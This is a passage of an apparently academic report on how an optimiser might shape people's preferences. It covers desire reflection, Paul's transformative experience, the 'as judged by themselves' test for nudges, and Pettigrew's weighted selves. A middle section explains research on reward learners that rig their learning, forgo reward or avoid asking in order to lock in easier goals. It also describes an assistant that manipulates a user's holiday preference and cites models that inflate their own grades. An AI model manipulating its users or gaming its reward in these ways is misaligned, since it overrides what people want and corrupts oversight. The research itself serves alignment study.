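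Even for pure learning, it matters how one measures desire. A 2008 blog post, *Desire Reflection*, gives a counterexample to the principle. Mary buys a $1 lottery ticket with a 50% chance of winning $1,000. If she hadn't bought one, an administrative error would still have given her a tiny chance of winning. She later forgets whether she bought a ticket and learns only whether she won. Whether she won or lost, she will then hope that she didn't pay the dollar. She can foresee this and is still right to buy the ticket.

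The trouble arises because, in her later desires, she takes the result as given and ignores that buying the ticket helped bring it about. The post shows that a conditional version of desire reflection, modelled on van Fraassen's original principle, survives this case. Arntzenius took a similar problem as a reason to value acts by what they cause. On either view, the fact that a person could foresee wishing she had done otherwise does not show that her decision was a mistake or that someone engineered it.

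Arntzenius also recognises that utilities at different times may not be on a common scale, so he asks only that some permissible rescaling satisfy the equation. If influence adds 20 to every score a person gives, she is then not wrongly counted as violating desire reflection, because subtracting 20 from her later scores restores the original numbers.

### When there is nothing to be right about

Now suppose instead that Ruth already knows everything about next year's programme and her fundamental tastes will change by June. Her June valuation is then not a better estimate of anything she was trying to estimate in January, so she has no reason to adopt it early. (If she wanted the ticket only for the enjoyment, a coming change in what she enjoys would be useful information, and she should already value the opera ticket more. But that would be a derived change.)

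Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, explains the contrast between belief and desire. Beliefs always aim at the truth, and the truth about a given matter stays the same, so a better-informed future self is an authority on it. But what it is reasonable to prefer can change without anyone becoming better informed, because people become attached to things.

Harman gives the example of a fourteen-year-old girl who is considering having a baby. If she has one, she will love the child and be glad that she didn't wait. That later preference will be reasonable and won't depend on misleading evidence. But there is no child for her to love yet, and she should now prefer to wait until she is older. So people should not always adopt the preferences they reasonably expect to have, even when they won't be in a worse position to judge. It is hard to believe that the mother ought to wish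 her child had never been born, so it is also hard to maintain that her later preference is a mistake.

Requiring fundamental changes to satisfy desire reflection would therefore rule out too much. A pupil who knew that a good teacher would lead her to love mathematics would have to love it before the first lesson or avoid the lessons.

### A learner that can choose what it learns

A machine that learns what people want can face a similar problem. It is uncertain about its reward function at first, so it learns about the function while trying to score well by it. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) asked when such a machine would gain by steering the result of its learning.

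A child who asks one parent which career to pursue and treats the answer as final illustrates the problem. The child could end up with either of two reward functions. The banker function, R_B, gives 10 because banking is an easy way to do well, and the doctor function, R_D, gives only 1. Whichever function the child ends up with is used to calculate the score.

The general model has four parts:

- A history h is everything the learner does and observes from start to finish.
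- An environment μ specifies how the world would respond to anything the learner might do.
- The prior ξ gives the learner's initial probability for each environment.
- The learning process ρ gives the probability P(R | h, ρ) of each reward function R after history h.

The expected reward function after a history is the average of the possible reward functions, weighted by these probabilities:

e(h) = Σ P(R | h, ρ) R

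A learning process is **unriggable** if, whatever has happened so far (call this hₘ), the sum

Σ P(h | hₘ, π, ξ) e(h)

over all complete histories h is the same for every policy π. No policy of the learner can then change the expected reward function it will end up with.

A learning process is **uninfluenceable** if some rule η assigns probabilities to reward functions on the basis of the environment alone, so that for every R and h,

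P(R | h, ρ) = Σ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h, ξ),

with the sum taken over environments. The learner's actions may affect how much it finds out, but they can't affect what there is to find out.

Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable because of the reflection principle for belief. The learner's expected future probability for each environment equals its present probability, whatever the learner plans to do. If the environment alone determines the reward function, the expected reward function can't depend on the plan either.

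Whether the child's learning process has these properties depends on what the child believes about the parents. The table shows three possibilities.

| What the child believes | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Type of process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 0.5 | 0.5 | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent independently gives either answer with equal probability | 0.5 | 0.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
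| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

When the parents agree, the child learns something by asking either of them. In the riggable case, the child expects 10 from asking the mother and 1 from asking the father, so the child can choose the answer by choosing whom to ask.

The example of the independent parents shows why the two properties differ. Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". If the process were uninfluenceable, this environment would determine a single probability for R_B. But a child would become certain of R_B after asking the mother and of R_D after asking the father. The probability of R_B would have to be both 1 and 0, so no suitable rule η exists.

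### Giving up reward for certain

A riggable learner can do something worse than favour the convenient answer. Suppose the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", and asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 under both reward functions.

| Action | Value by the banker function | Value by the doctor function | Score the learner receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | 9, by the banker function |
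| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | 1, by the doctor function |

Asking the father scores one point higher under both functions, so the learner is certain to lose a point by asking the mother. It asks her anyway because doing so makes the banker function the one that counts, and that function gives higher scores.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that a learner that maximises its expected score never makes such a sacrifice if its learning process is unriggable. This is easy to see for an uninfluenceable process, because the learner's actions can't change which reward function applies. They also prove that a process is riggable exactly when one could relabel its reward functions, without changing the structure of the learning, so that the best policy makes such a sacrifice. The relabelling is necessary because a riggable learner does not always have an opportunity to make the sacrifice with its actual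 reward functions.

In a computer simulation of the example, riggable learners also sometimes refused to learn. The learner moved around a small grid, where it could visit a parent, collect money or collect a stethoscope, and each move lowered its score by 0.1. In one version, it knew that both parents would say "doctor", but the learning process counted the matter as undecided until it asked. Going straight for the money therefore scored 4.9 (half of 10, minus 0.1 for the move), so the learner took the money and never asked. Under the reward function that both parents would have named, this scored −0.1, whereas fetching the stethoscope would have scored 0.9. Alice's assistant would have a similar reason not to ask about her diet if it expected an inconvenient answer.

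*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) provides some experimental evidence that language models exploit control over their own scores. When a model's grade for its own work determined its reward, its reward rose to nearly the maximum while its accuracy stayed low. Grades did not inflate in this way when they had no effect on the reward. This is only analogous to rigging, since the models raised a score directly and did not change which reward function applied.

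### Letting a coin decide

An unriggable process can still replace what a person wants. Suppose a travel assistant thinks there is a 70% chance that Omar wants a holiday by the sea and a 30% chance that he wants one in the mountains. Omar would know which if he stopped to think. The assistant can score 10 points by arranging whichever holiday he ends up wanting, but it would lose 1 point for asking him, because he finds its questions tiresome. It could instead toss a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, then persuade him to want the sea if it lands heads or the mountains if it lands tails. It loses no points for persuading him, and whichever it does first, asking or tossing, settles which holiday he ends up wanting.

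Both policies give a 0.7 chance of the sea and a 0.3 chance of the mountains, so the expected reward function is the same and the process is unriggable. The assistant tosses the coin because that scores 10, while asking scores 9. The result matches what Omar would have said in 58% of cases (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58). In the other 42%, he wants and goes on a holiday he would not have chosen.

No forecaster could object that the assistant had pushed Omar in a predictable direction. The chatbot in the Hong Kong study did something similar with ratings of exactly 5, choosing at random which way to push them. The average of those ratings might not have changed, even though the chatbot was trying to change every one.

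The assistant's process is influenceable, because if Omar would say "the sea" and the coin would land tails, the reward function depends on whether the assistant asks Omar or tosses the coin.

Armstrong and colleagues give an example in which a learner chooses to reverse its goal. A coin toss decides whether the learner plays white or black at chess, and it gets the reward function for winning with that colour. Before the toss, it can swap which reward function goes with each colour. Either way, it has a 50% chance of each function, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap, the learner is rewarded for losing, and it swaps because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

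In the grid simulation, the learner that treated the parents' answers as independent asked the father because he was closer. If the mother's answer was the right one, this policy was worth only 2.45 on average, although the learner scored it at 5.2. Asking the mother would have been worth 5.0.

### When the two properties coincide

Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. Suppose a learning process is unriggable. Then there is another process, with a possibly larger set of environments and a new prior, that has three properties:

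1. The learner's predictions about what it will observe are unchanged.
2. The expected reward function after every complete history is unchanged.
3. The new process is uninfluenceable.

For a learning process, being unriggable and being uninfluenceable are equivalent in expectation when the set of possible environments is large enough. The set of all deterministic environments is always large enough.

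The theorem is less reassuring than it may sound, because the new process can use reward functions that nobody would recognise. For the child with independent parents, Armstrong and colleagues construct the following:

| Mother's answer | Father's answer | Reward function in the new process |
|---|---|---|
| Banker | Banker | 1.5 R_B − 0.5 R_D |
| Banker | Doctor | 0.5 R_B + 0.5 R_D |
| Doctor | Banker | 0.5 R_B + 0.5 R_D |
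| Doctor | Doctor | 1.5 R_D − 0.5 R_B |

If the mother says "banker", the father is equally likely to give either answer. The average of the first two rows is then exactly R_B, as in the original process. But when both parents say "banker", the new reward function penalises the child for doing well as a doctor, a penalty neither parent suggested.

The learner's expected scores are also unchanged, and therefore so are its best policies. This means the theorem doesn't stop the travel assistant from tossing its coin. It shows that we could describe the assistant as learning a fact about the world, if that fact can concern a strange mixture of holidays. A designer who wants Omar's own answer to count has to require the process to be uninfluenceable with the reward functions it actually uses, and to depend on the right fact. The second requirement is needed because a process that learned what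 Omar wanted and then pursued the opposite would also be uninfluenceable.

One way to obtain such a fact is to refer to something beyond the learner's control. Armstrong and colleagues compare three instructions about a reward function written in an envelope. If the learner must use the function that someone wrote an hour ago, it can't influence which function that is. If it must use whatever function will be there in an hour, it can write its own. If it must use the function that would have been there in an hour had nobody switched it on, it can still write a message, but this won't change what would have been there otherwise. More generally, a designer can make any learning process uninfluenceable by fixing a default policy and using the reward function that the learner would have ended up with under that policy.

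### What the person has to supply

An uninfluenceable learning process needs a fact to learn. There may well be a fact about which holiday Omar would choose if he stopped to think, but it is less clear that there is one about what a pupil will value in thirty years. Commenters on an online post, *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, disagreed about whether such facts already exist. One argued that people's values must already exist in the workings of their brains, since otherwise they would have no reason to care what they concluded after long reflection. Another replied that people have no sufficiently detailed preferences about the distant future until they reflect, so there is nothing yet for a machine to find.

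The second commenter seems closer to the truth about fundamental changes. The pupil's brain presumably determines how she would respond to each possible teacher, but different teachers might bring her to love different things, and there may be nothing about her that makes one of these outcomes correct. A designer could choose one teacher as the default and define her values as whatever she would come to love with that teacher. This would give the optimiser a target it couldn't influence, but the designer would have decided much of what counts as her values.

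The process also needs a prior. For desire reflection to apply to the pupil, she would need to assign a probability to each set of values she might come to have, including values she can't yet imagine, and few people could do this. If a designer supplied the prior instead, a mistake could matter a great deal, since changing only the prior turns the child's learning process in the first table from uninfluenceable to riggable.

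Even with a correct prior, a process may become riggable once the optimiser can find things out before it asks. Suppose the child with independent parents overhears the mother praising banks and so knows what she will say. Asking her will certainly produce the banker function, while asking the father will produce it only half the time, so the child can rig the result by choosing whom to ask. An assistant that has read years of someone's messages will often know how that person would answer a question, and how the answer would change if the assistant asked on a different day or in different words.

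Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it runs. To avoid this, designers would have to decide in advance what counts as a person's answer and how the learner should interpret it. But people who are still growing will sometimes have good reason to revise those instructions, and an optimiser that can influence the revisions can influence what it learns.

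## Transformative experience and approval given after the change

The pupil could not assign probabilities to values she was unable to imagine, and adults facing the biggest choices of their lives may have the same problem. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people cannot rationally decide whether to have a first child by imagining what it would be like, which is how most of them try to decide. If she is right, asking people beforehand whether they want to change will sometimes not produce a reliable answer. People can be asked afterwards, when they know what the change was like, but by then the change itself may have caused them to approve of it.

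### Learning something new and becoming someone new

Paul distinguishes two ways an experience can transform a person. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches someone what she could not have learned without having that kind of experience, and personally transformative if it changes her core preferences or how she experiences being herself. Friedman (2015) quotes these definitions from Paul's book on the subject in *Epistemically Transformative Experience*. In *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience*, Randell (2023) gives a first taste of durian fruit as an example of the first kind, and divorce and therapy as possible examples of the second.

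An experience can transform someone in one of these ways without the other. Tasting a durian for the first time teaches someone what it tastes like but rarely changes their life. A recovered gambler who relapses already knows what gambling is like, but the relapse may still change what matters most to him. Paul is mainly interested in experiences that transform people in both ways, but this report uses "transformative" for either.

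Paul explains the first kind with a thought experiment from Frank Jackson. A brilliant neuroscientist has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room and knows every scientific fact about colour vision. When she walks out and sees something red, she learns what seeing red is like. In Paul's version, she also couldn't have known beforehand whether the sight would delight or terrify her, or how strongly. Paul thinks people are in the same position before they have their first child.

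### Why Paul thinks the usual way of choosing fails

Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, argues roughly as follows:

1. To choose rationally, a person must be able to give each relevant outcome at least an approximate value.
2. When people decide in the usual way whether to have a child, the outcome that matters most is what having one would be like for them.
3. Having a first child is epistemically transformative, so they can't know beforehand what it would be like.
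4. Someone who can't know what an experience would be like can't rationally give it even an approximate value.
5. So nobody can rationally choose in this way to have a first child, or to remain childless.

Paul's conclusion is about a method of choosing whether to have a child. She allows that a couple who wanted an heir, or more hands to work the farm, might rationally choose to have one for that reason.

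Decision theorists have rules for choosing in ignorance, but Paul says these don't help. Under the "maximin" rule, for example, people pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A diner can use it on an unfamiliar menu because he has eaten good and bad seafood before. He doesn't need to know how likely each outcome is, but he does need to know how bad the worst one would be. Someone who has never tasted anything like Vegemite doesn't know how bad it could taste to them.

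In her 2014 book, Paul proposes that people choose for the sake of discovery instead. A woman deciding whether to become a mother would ask whether she wants to find out what motherhood is like, rather than how much she would enjoy it. Paul calls the value of such a discovery "revelatory value". The woman can know that she wants to find out before she knows what motherhood is like.

Critics have pointed out that Paul's argument relies on how an experience feels, while her solution relies on a value independent of that feeling. Her proposal would also be a poor guard against manipulation. Joining a cult would teach most people something they could not have learned otherwise, so a desire for discovery would give them a reason to join too. An optimiser could encourage that desire and then offer whichever new life scored best.

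### Treating one's own reactions as uncertain

Richard Pettigrew has replied that decision theory was designed for uncertainty and can handle uncertainty about one's own reactions. Randell explains that Pettigrew's method is to list the values a person might come to place on the outcome and give each a probability based on statistics and other people's testimony.

Suppose Nadia assigns a value of 10 to a life without children. From what she has heard and read, she thinks there is a 60% chance that she would assign motherhood a value of 30 and a 40% chance that she would assign it a value of −10. The expected value of having a child is then 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × (−10) = 14, which is more than 10, so she should have one. She can calculate this without knowing what motherhood feels like.

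Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa support this reply in *Expecting the Unexpected* (2015). They argue that a new experience usually resembles some old ones, and that the partial knowledge this gives us is often enough to estimate how desirable the new one would be. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, also argues that a woman could rationally decide whether to have a child by relying on what others tell her about the value of motherhood, even if she couldn't imagine it.

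Paul answers that looking after a niece is too different from having one's own child, and that relying on statistics would require people to disregard their own feelings. Some studies she cites found that parents with children at home were on average less satisfied with their lives, though the evidence was mixed. In Paul's view, if Sally has always believed that a child would make her happy, it would be bizarre for her to decide against one because of an average. But Sally could use the average and still treat her lifelong wish as evidence that she would differ from the average parent, though Paul doubts that anyone yet has the data to say how much that wish should count.

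Mathony and Messerli found no systematic difference in how accurately people forecast their own happiness following transformative events and ordinary ones. This is some evidence that Paul's barrier is less specific to transformative experiences, although people forecast the effects of ordinary events rather badly.

Randell raises a different difficulty, about where Nadia's numbers come from. A standard way to measure how much a person values an outcome is to find a gamble they like equally well. If the best outcome is worth 10 and the worst 0, and they are indifferent between a third outcome and a gamble with a 75% chance of the best and a 25% chance of the worst, the third is worth 7.5. This method works only if risk has no value of its own. But danger is part of what makes mountaineering worthwhile to mountaineers, and Randell argues that risk can also add to the value of other transformative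 experiences, such as becoming a teacher. In such cases, people's attitudes to gambles would be a misleading measure of how much they value the outcome. This casts doubt on the precision of the sum, but Nadia could still learn something useful from other parents.

Other critics attack the second premise. Krister Bykvist and Orri Stefánsson use the term "texture fetishists" for people who judge an outcome largely by what it is like to experience. Derek, who wanted to be a poet although he would hate the life, was not one. Most prospective parents also care about their partner's wishes, their finances and the child. If such considerations favour having a child by 40 points, and the experience itself could add or subtract at most 25, having a child is the better choice whatever the experience is like. Paul replies that the experience could be so good or so bad that it outweighs everything else.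 That is possible, but it doesn't mean everyone has to give the experience so much weight.

So Paul's conclusion seems too strong as a claim about what people can rationally decide. But these replies mostly address the problem of not knowing what an experience would be like. The 30 in Nadia's calculation is the value she might place on motherhood once she was a mother. If she now cares more about her career than about family life, and motherhood would reverse this, the calculation uses her later values without any reason to favor them over her current ones.

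### Big decisions

In *Big Decisions*, Ullmann-Margalit (2006) compares decision theory to Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for atoms or galaxies. She suggests that decision theory works for middle-sized decisions but may not apply to very small ones, or to very big ones that change the person who makes them.

Ullmann-Margalit describes a man who hesitated to have children because all his friends had become boring after having theirs. He eventually had a child, became boring just as he had feared, and was happy. Before the change, he didn't want the preferences he later approved of having. She answers the question of whether he chose rightly with more questions: "Who is asking? Who is answering, and on whose behalf?"

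This man predicted his future accurately, so better information would not have helped him. Before such a change, a person's preferences may not determine whether it would be good for them. An optimiser told to serve those preferences therefore has no clear instruction about the change, but it may still have a strong incentive to act, because one of the two possible people, changed or unchanged, will be much easier to satisfy.

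The optimiser may also be better than Nadia at predicting her reactions. She would then have to trust its prediction of what she will come to value, even though it stood to gain from her choice.

In an earlier essay, *Opting*, Ullmann-Margalit contrasted "opting", her term for deliberate self-transforming choices, with converting and drifting. Drifting is especially relevant to manipulation, because people who drift into a new life never consciously decide to. A recommender that shifted someone's interests slightly every evening could change them as much as a religious conversion would, but there would be no evening when it made sense to ask for their consent.

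### Better off, as judged by themselves

People who can't judge a change beforehand may be able to judge it later. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed a standard of this sort for "nudges", which steer people's choices without removing any options. Examples include putting salad at the front of a cafeteria and enrolling employees in a pension scheme that they are free to leave. Thaler and Sunstein say that nudges should aim to make people better off, "as judged by themselves".

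Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, spells this out by counting a nudge as legitimate if the person, after being nudged, would be glad of it given all the relevant evidence, unlimited time and computing power, and no irrational habits of thought. It matters that they would be glad of the nudge and not only the choice, because someone who values making their own mistakes might be glad to have eaten the salad but resent having been steered towards it.

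The idealisation makes the test harder to exploit than a satisfaction survey. Bob, the convert to conspiracy theories, would give his recommender the top rating, but he might not if he had all the evidence and reasoned well. Alice, whose assistant soothed away her worries about her diet, might also object once she understood what it had done. But information and clear thinking would not necessarily undo a change in fundamental preferences. If an optimiser has given someone a new taste that doesn't depend on a mistake, the idealised version of that person will have it too.

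Nobody can observe the idealised answer, and estimating it requires a view about which habits of thought are irrational. In one of Pettigrew's examples, a worker pays £140 a month into a pension, and a nudge would raise this to £200. Whether the worker would approve depends on how much they discount their future happiness, and theorists disagree about how much discounting is rational. An optimiser allowed to settle such questions could classify inconvenient preferences as errors.

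*Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) separates easy cases from hard ones. A heart patient who forgets his pills is glad when his doctor texts him a reminder. A smoker who wishes he had never started is glad when gruesome pictures on the packet make him quit. Both wanted the result all along. In Sunstein's informal online survey of about 200 people, 70% said they had some self-control problem, so cases like the smoker's may be common.

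The hard cases are those where the nudge creates the preference. In one, an employer automatically enrols a worker in a cheap health plan with limited cover, and she comes to prefer it to the alternatives, but she would have preferred the expensive, comprehensive plan if the employer had enrolled her in that instead. She will judge herself better off under either plan, so the employer can't use the test to choose between them. Sunstein admits that this is not entirely comforting and recalls the end of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, where Winston Smith loves Big Brother.

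He still defends the test as a constraint. If a cafeteria nudged a customer towards salad and she hated it, the nudge would fail the test. The test would therefore rule out clumsy interventions. But an optimiser that can influence what people like will select changes that also make people approve of them, and the test does not steer it towards any other kind.

In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) conclude that the test is indeterminate for transformative experiences, because people might be happy with their choices either way. Pettigrew discusses an earlier version of their paper and illustrates the problem with a person who prefers to remain childless, for the sake of friends, volunteering and other projects. The government nudges this person into adopting. They bond with the child, come to prefer family life by a wide margin, and are sincerely glad of the nudge. The nudge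 passes the test, even though the government pushed them towards something they didn't want, knowing they would come to want it.

Pettigrew thinks a very powerful actor should not shape people's aims in this way, for the same reason that a government should not put party propaganda in schools. This objection applies equally to a company whose assistant talks to millions of people every day. Pettigrew considers it a better objection than saying that the government violated the parent's autonomy. On some influential accounts, autonomy requires only that people endorse their aims after reflecting on them and on how they were formed, and the happy parent may well do so.

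### "I'll be glad I did it"

People often use the same reasoning on themselves. Harman describes deciding whether to work on a philosophy paper or go to the cinema. She realises that if she works, she will be glad tomorrow that she did, and concludes that she should work. This looks like good reasoning.

"I'll be glad I did it" is plainly a bad reason to do something if the gladness will be unreasonable. Harman imagines a drug that leads people to make terrible choices and keeps them delighted with those choices and with having taken it. Knowing they would be delighted would give nobody a reason to take the drug. A guard against manipulation could perhaps exclude such cases by ignoring approval that results from false beliefs or distorted thinking, as the idealised test does.

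But the reasoning can also fail when the later gladness is entirely reasonable, as it would be for the fourteen-year-old considering a baby. Pettigrew adapts another of Harman's cases, in which Deborah has decided to have a child but currently has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will have an extremely high chance of developing an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, the virus will be gone and there will be no such risk. Yet if she conceives now, she will love the child and be glad she didn't wait, because waiting would have produced a different child. That later gladness gives her no good reason to conceive now.

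Harman shows that the reasoning in cases like this must be flawed. Deborah will be glad of her choice whether she conceives now or waits, so the reasoning implies that she should do both, which is impossible.

If Harman had gone to the cinema instead of working on the paper, she would presumably have wished the next day that she had worked. Her later gladness reflects something she already cared about, while Deborah's comes from an attachment that the choice itself creates. This suggests a stricter test, which counts later approval only if the person would also have regretted not changing. The test rejects the nudges towards adoption and immediate pregnancy, but it allows the gruesome pictures shown to the smoker, since without them he would have kept wishing he could quit.

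### Asking both before and after

A more obvious repair is to require approval both before and after the change. The happy parent and Deborah would both have objected beforehand, so their later approval would not be enough. Bob's original preferences would also have protected him.

Pettigrew argues that this repair fails too, using a case that draws on earlier work by Bykvist. A person without children places a high value on staying that way and a slightly higher value on becoming a parent. If they remain childless, they will keep these values and feel mild regret. If they become a parent, they will place a low value on their life, but an even lower value on the childless life they could have had. So they would approve of a nudge towards parenthood both before and after becoming a parent. Yet the nudge would have taken them from a life they valued highly to one they value very little.

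The unhappy parent also passes the test that looks for regret, as a comparison with the other cases shows.

| Person | Wanted the change beforehand | Glad of it afterwards | Would have regretted not changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoker who quits | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Happy parent | No | Yes | No |
| Deborah, if she conceives now | No | Yes | No |
| Unhappy parent | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The smoker and the unhappy parent give the same answers, although one change was good for the person and the other apparently was not. Approval shows only which of two lives someone prefers at a given time, not how good either life seems to them. An optimiser could therefore lower the value of both lives and still have the person's approval, as long as it lowered the value of the alternative by at least as much.

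A sceptic could reply that the unhappy parent is just scoring lives by a stricter standard. The parent still ranks the two lives in the same order as before, and Pettigrew's verdict depends on comparing scores given at different times. But this reply is hard to apply to someone who was flourishing and now finds little in life worth having. Pettigrew's own remedy is to use a weighted average of what the person values at different times.

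An optimiser could also bypass the repair, without making anyone unhappy, by dividing a change into stages. Peter would have refused to move straight from town A to town C, which he ranked last, but his moves from A to B and from B to C both pass the test. That may be fine for Peter, who was exploring by his own choice. It is more worrying if an optimiser chose B because it would lead him to C.

### How approval does against the three requirements

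A standard based on approval after the change allows for learning and growth. The pupil who came to love mathematics would endorse her lessons, even if she had dreaded them. Sunstein describes a driver who liked talking on his phone at the wheel until a set of vivid warnings stopped him, and who now can't imagine why anyone would do it. His later judgement deserves more weight than his earlier one.

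Requiring approval beforehand as well could prevent some of this growth, because the driver and the pupil might both have said no. A designer could instead ask what they would have said with full information. The driver would probably have agreed, since he had underestimated a danger. The pupil might still have refused, because facts about mathematics alone might not make her love it before she has studied it. If Paul is even partly right, there are also changes that a person asked beforehand could only honestly say they can't judge.

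Approval given after a change can't rule out manipulation on its own, because this test accepts any change that makes the person glad of it. Requiring approval beforehand as well is considerably better, because it stops an optimiser from imposing a change that the person currently opposes. But it doesn't stop changes made in stages, or changes that leave a person worse off but still preferring the life they have.

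Approval given after the change also fails the requirement that the optimiser be unable to influence the guard, because the optimiser has already changed the person who approves. Approval given before the change is safer only if the person gives it before the optimiser has had any influence on them. That may be possible for a single nudge, but an assistant that has talked to someone every day for a year has already helped shape the person whose permission it seeks.

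## Aggregating the preferences of past, present and future selves

The unhappy parent passed every test based on approval, even though they came to value both lives much less. A designer could instead have the optimiser target Pettigrew's weighted average of what a person values at different times, so that both the original person's values and the changed person's would count.

### Three answers Pettigrew rejects

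*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) describes Aneri, who can join the police or become a conservation officer. She currently values conformity a little more than directing her own work. With these values she would find police work frustrating and conservation work fairly satisfying. But people's values tend to adapt to their jobs, and in the police she would come to value conformity much more. Police work would then suit her slightly better than conservation work would suit her with her current values. Telling her to act on her values doesn't help, because she needs to know which ones.

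Perhaps Aneri's values never change. Someone who wants lemon sorbet on Monday and dark chocolate on Friday may want the same thing all week, a pleasant taste. Aneri might always want to be in situations she approves of at the time. This view resembles Stigler and Becker's claim that tastes are stable. It means scoring each moment of her life by the preferences she has at that moment. Pettigrew objects that she would then have to accept any change of values, however drastic, that left her better satisfied. The original Bob could make the same complaint about the real-time objective, because it led to his conversion.

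The view is also a bad guide for Chinara, who is thinking of writing a novel. While writing, she will want to have written one, but she will stop caring once it is finished. So she will never have what she wants at the time she wants it, yet it would hardly be irrational for her to write.

Another answer appeals to a utility over utilities. For example, Giang values only seriousness but wishes he valued frivolity a little more, and this wish could settle whether he should see more of a light-hearted friend. Pettigrew replies that such wishes often change along with the values they concern, and that they don't automatically take priority. Strohmaier (2021), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, a review of Pettigrew's book, suggests that readers may think the idea deserves more than three pages, especially since it reappears in a later chapter. That seems fair, because Giang's wish looks like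 a good reason for him to see his friend.

The remaining answer is that there is one true utility function, and people who change their values are changing their opinions about it. Effie, who is twenty, thinks an army career is equally likely to be truly worth 9 or 1, so she values it at 5. By thirty she will be 90% confident in one of these values, and will value the career at either 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2 or 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8. She thinks these are equally likely, and their average is 5, the same as her current valuation, so she satisfies desire reflection.

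A designer would welcome such a function, since an uninfluenceable learning process needs a fact to learn. But for the function to exist, there would have to be a fact about whether studying physics is better than playing in a band, and about exactly how much better. Pettigrew accepts that some things are objectively better than others but finds this much objectivity implausible.

### Local and global utilities

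Pettigrew's own answer treats a person as a group whose members are that person's selves at different times. A self's local utilities represent what it values at its own time. Global utilities are the ones a person should use to make decisions, and they are weighted averages of the local ones:

global utility of an outcome = Σ (weight of each self) × (that self's local utility for the outcome)

The sum covers only the selves who exist in that outcome, and their weights add up to 1. The person then maximises expected global utility, using the probabilities they assign now.

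Suppose Aneri values police work at 3 and conservation at 5. If she joins the police, she will come to value police work at 10. If she chooses conservation, her values will stay the same. She ignores her past selves and gives her present self a weight of α and her future self a weight of 1 − α. The global utility of police work is then 3α + 10(1 − α), and that of conservation is 5. She should join the police if 10 − 7α > 5, or α < 5/7.

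Pettigrew averages values but not beliefs, and he defends the difference by analogy with decisions made for a group. Someone choosing on behalf of others can treat their beliefs as evidence, update her own and act on the result. This is fair to everyone, because they all wanted to get the facts right. But if she acts on her own values and treats theirs merely as information, she leaves out something they cared about.

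Pettigrew also argues that the compromise between selves should be a weighted average. If one self values parenthood at 8 and another at 128, a compromise of 150 is further from both than 128 is. A theorem of Bruno de Finetti's shows that, for any number of selves and outcomes, if a compromise is not a weighted average, some other compromise lies closer to every self. Pettigrew gives five conditions to justify measuring this distance like the distance between points in space. This is a good reason to average, but it doesn't determine the weights, since 9 and 127 are both weighted averages of 8 and 128.

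### The two parents

Pettigrew puts numbers on the cases of the happy and unhappy parents.

| Person and time | Local utility of being child-free | Local utility of being a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Happy parent, before deciding | 12 | 8 |
| Happy parent, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, before deciding | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, after adopting | 8 | 12 |

In both cases, someone who doesn't adopt keeps their original values. Suppose that, before deciding, each person gives their present self three times as much weight as their future self, so that the weights are 3/4 and 1/4. For the happy parent,

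global utility of adopting = 3/4 × 8 + 1/4 × 128 = 38,

while staying child-free has a global utility of 12, because every self in that life values it at 12. For the unhappy parent,

global utility of adopting = 3/4 × 128 + 1/4 × 12 = 99,

while staying child-free has a global utility of 120. So the first person should adopt and the second should not, although each of them currently prefers the opposite.

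Pettigrew uses these sums to revise Thaler and Sunstein's test for nudges, so that a nudge is legitimate if the person's global utilities favour it both before and after. The person's weights may change in between, since people often give most weight to whichever self is choosing. If the happy parent gives their new self a weight of 3/4 after adopting, parenthood has a global utility of 3/4 × 128 + 1/4 × 8 = 98, so a nudge towards adoption passes at both times. The same nudge fails for the unhappy parent, whose global utilities don't favour it beforehand.

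This solves the problem of the unhappy parent. An optimiser gains nothing by making a person value every life less, because the lives that didn't involve this change keep their old scores. Pettigrew introduced the happy parent case to show that the original test was too permissive, yet his own test also allows the nudge, given these weights. He could say that a person who gives a future self a quarter of the weight has already agreed to take that self's happiness into account. But this defence works only if the person chose the weights freely.

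### Putting selves on one scale

These sums, like the sum of the two Bobs' scores, assume that a point means the same to every self. But utility scales have no natural zero or unit. The choice of zero matters here because different outcomes contain different selves. At a weight of 1/4, adding 20 to all of a future parent's scores would raise the global utility of adopting by 5 without changing the global utility of staying child-free.

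Pettigrew considers several ways to find a common scale. The economist John Harsanyi suggested that people can imagine being someone else and compare that life with their own from the inside. Pettigrew doubts that people can do this with a very different future self, and Paul denies that they can do it before a transformative experience.

The philosopher Jacob Ross, writing about uncertainty between moral theories, looked for outcomes that have the same value under each theory. Aneri could similarly look for something her present and future selves value equally, such as chocolate ice cream, since joining the police presumably won't affect how much she likes it. But utilities apply primarily to complete outcomes, which include her job. If she comes to value police work more, she will value every life as a police officer more, with or without chocolate ice cream.

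Pettigrew's solution is to match intervals. Suppose Aneri used to value a life in the police at 3. She judges that its value to her has since risen by as much as the difference between the values she used to give two other lives. If that difference was 2, she now values the police life at 5 on her old scale. This judgement and a second one like it, about a different outcome, together fix the zero and unit of her new scale relative to her old one.

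People may be able to make such comparisons roughly. But they have to remember how strongly they used to feel, and an assistant that talks to them every day could influence those memories. Randell's objection to measuring utilities through gambles applies here too.

### Arrow's theorem and related results

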